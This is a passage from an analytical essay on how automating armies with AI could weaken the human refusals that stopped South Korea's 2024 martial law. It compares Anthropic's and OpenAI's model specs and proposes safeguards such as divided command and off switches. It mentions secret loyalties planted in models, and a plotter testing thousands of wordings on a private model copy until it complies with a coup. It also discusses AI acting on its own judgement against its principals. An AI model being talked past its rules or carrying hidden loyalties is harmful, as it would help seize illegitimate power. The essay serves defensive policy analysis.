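Much of the resistance was slow and quiet. An officer could drive slowly, ask for clarification or stay near a bridge without openly defying anyone. An AI system would probably either carry out the order quickly or refuse it, unless its designers had planned for this kind of delay. Armies could restore some of the lost time by requiring a waiting period before any large domestic deployment of robots, though a president could claim that an emergency left no time to wait.

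Automation could also replace many separate judgements with one. Suppose a plot needs ten officers, and each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If ten copies of an AI model with the same 20 per cent chance of refusing replace them, and all respond to the order in the same way, the chance falls to 20 per cent. Real officers influence one another, so 89 per cent is too high, but the difference would still be large. Using identical copies can also make a coup harder, because if the model refuses, the plotter can't find a more compliant copy.

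### AI that follows the law

O'Keefe et al. call an AI agent that breaks the law for its principal an "AI henchman". They want governments to use law-following AI instead, meaning agents that obey the law even when the person in command tells them not to. Such an agent would check each order against the law before acting and refuse illegal ones. It could make up for some of the refusals that are lost when AI replaces people, for example by refusing an order to drag lawmakers out of parliament.

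Planting a secret loyalty may not be illegal, so Davidson and colleagues also want model specs to contain more specific rules, such as one requiring AI research systems to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty or get around security. They want several independent groups to try to make the models break these rules before anyone relies on them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

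The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 bans it absolutely from helping any person or group seize an extreme and illegitimate degree of control over society, the military or the economy. The ban applies to flagrant cases. In less obvious ones, Claude has to judge whether someone is gaining power through a fair process or through fraud, coercion or evasion of constitutional limits. It should also consider whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether they are acting openly. Claude is meant to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have always needed, and to refuse even if Anthropic makes the request.

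The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has no separate rule about coups, but several of its general principles would apply to one. They rule out using OpenAI's models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding people's participation in civic life. The spec also ranks instructions by authority, so that its highest rules override instructions from users and business customers, and even the system messages that OpenAI sends to a model. Together, these provisions would give a model grounds to refuse many of the steps in a coup, but Anthropic's rule is clearer about seizing power and about the possibility that the developer is behind it.

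Neither document can stop a developer from training a different model. Claude should refuse an executive's improper request, but an executive who controls the training could remove the rule against complying. Outside audits of the training matter for this reason.

The documents also have gaps. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and says some specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI applies its broadest principles to all deployments, but its spec has no guidance on what a model commanding weapons should do if a president and a legislature give it conflicting orders. A military that buys a specialised model therefore can't assume it will refuse to help with a coup just because the public version would.

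Both companies discourage their models from reporting wrongdoing on their own initiative. This is sensible while models often misjudge what they see, but it conflicts with Davidson and colleagues' proposal that AI systems alert independent people to a plot. A developer could reconcile the two by giving the model an authorised channel to a named group that the chief executive doesn't control.

Written rules also don't guarantee good behaviour. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave twelve leading models a very large number of requests that forced them to choose between competing values, and found more than 70,000 cases in which the models' responses differed significantly. Frequent violations of OpenAI's spec by its own models were at least five times as common in cases of strong disagreement. The study wasn't about coups, but it suggests that compliance is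 worst where rules conflict or are open to interpretation, as they would be in a constitutional crisis. A better test for this purpose would give models realistic military orders, including some from the developer's own leaders.

### Several commanders, several suppliers and an off switch

Davidson and colleagues propose limiting how much military AI any one person can command, but how well this would work depends on what the rest of the army does. Davidson estimates that if ten commanders each controlled a tenth of the robots, one of them could still carry out a coup while the other nine stood idle. De Bruin's research supports this concern, since it found that counterbalancing worked mainly because some forces resisted. Divided command would therefore need rules on when the other commanders must defend the legislature, as well as limits on how many robots each controls.

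It would also need to stop the president from bypassing the structure. Yoon phoned commanders directly. If a commander refused, a president could try to replace him within minutes with someone more willing. A law could bar a new commander from controlling the robots until a legislative committee had confirmed him. The delay might lead to deaths if the previous commander had died in a war, so the law could let an existing deputy take over temporarily.

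Buying AI from several suppliers would restore some of the independent judgement that is lost with a single model. If three models each had an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order, the chance that at least one refused would be about 49 per cent. One refusal would help only if the plotter needed all three models, and the benefit would be smaller if the models had learned from similar legal texts and all made the same mistake.

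Colonel Kim had something like the human-controlled off switch that Davidson and colleagues suggest. The helicopters needed his permission, and he wasn't under the command of the unit that wanted to fly. Robots could similarly be made to require a code from outside their chain of command to operate near a parliament or a court. Plotters would target whoever held the code, and an enemy might steal it to disable the army. Limiting the code to certain places inside the country would reduce the second danger, because an enemy couldn't use it to stop the robots from fighting at the border.

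### AI for legislatures and courts

South Korea's lawmakers didn't need AI to vote against martial law, but if the military were automated, lawmakers would need to know whether its robots would comply with the vote. A legislature with its own technical experts and the shared access to AI that Davidson and colleagues propose could test military systems beforehand and check the executive's claims about an emergency.

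Hadshar told Qureshi that today's checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speeds, and may not adapt automatically to AI. She expects events to move so fast that journalists and courts will have to use AI to decide what deserves their attention. If an executive agency or a single company supplied that AI, it could influence what judges noticed without giving them orders. Courts would be safer with systems from more than one supplier and technical staff who didn't work for the executive.

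Equal access to AI would have helped the Constitutional Court more than the Assembly. The judges took four months to rule, and AI might have shortened that, for instance by sorting evidence. But a faster ruling is useful only if someone enforces it, so equal access depends on the other measures.

### When the law is unclear

On the night of martial law, South Korean police commanders argued about whether they had to enforce the decree banning political activity. According to testimony in Asia Business Daily's *On Martial Law Day, Police Blocked National Assembly*, a senior officer who had qualified as a lawyer said the decree had legal force in an emergency. The Seoul police chief then ordered his officers to enforce it. That same night, military lawyers were calling related orders illegal. Two AI systems trained to follow the law could disagree in the same way, and a court might need months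 to decide whether an order was lawful.

Davidson and colleagues also ask what an AI should do when authorities disagree about the law or it lacks the context to judge an order. They add that military leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade other AI systems to support a coup. A leader with a private copy of the army's model could test thousands of wordings on it until one worked. Testing them on human officers is harder because each attempt risks exposing the plot.

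Narrow rules would help more than a general duty to obey the law. For example, designers could forbid robots to stop legislators from entering their own building or voting. In Seoul, a robot with that rule wouldn't have had to decide whether martial law was valid. The plotters could still lie to it. Colonel Cho said in his defence that he thought he was taking part in an unannounced counter-terrorism drill, and a robot might believe the same. To guard against this, the rule could require confirmation from the speaker of the legislature before troops entered the building for any reason.

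Whoever interprets such a rule still gains power. The president's lawyers, for example, could use it to exclude the opposition by deciding which lawmakers had lost their seats. Giving the decision to a court would be safer if judges could answer within an hour and the president couldn't quickly replace them. For the most dangerous orders, robots could also be designed to do nothing until both the court and the legislature agreed. That would sometimes prevent a legitimate operation, but this seems acceptable when the order is to use force against the country's own institutions.

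### When the law protects a bad government

AI that strictly obeys the law could also make a bad government almost impossible to remove. The German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 were breaking the law of the regime they served. An automated army that enforced that law perfectly would have protected Hitler and arrested the officers. Even peaceful protesters would be in danger if a dictator had lawfully banned protest.

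This is a serious objection to law-following AI in autocracies, and it would also apply to a democracy whose elected leader changed the law gradually. But blocking coups against dictators would often do less harm than it seems, because most successful coups in authoritarian regimes replace one authoritarian ruler with another, according to The Strategy Bridge. It would be worse to lose ordinary soldiers who refuse to shoot at crowds, since their refusal is valuable even without a coup.

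A ruler who has rewritten the law can make a harmful order lawful. Anthropic's constitution addresses this partly by telling Claude that laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power, and that it should consider what checks and balances are meant to protect against. This makes Claude less useful to such a ruler, but it also gives Anthropic's idea of legitimacy more influence, and few people would want an army's AI to decide for itself when a revolution is justified.

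Designers could avoid some of this by treating a refusal to use force differently from a decision to use it. A robot that refused to fire on unarmed citizens, whatever the law said, wouldn't have to decide who should govern the country. But a dictator could buy robots without that rule, so it would protect people only if someone had imposed it before he took power and could stop him from removing it.
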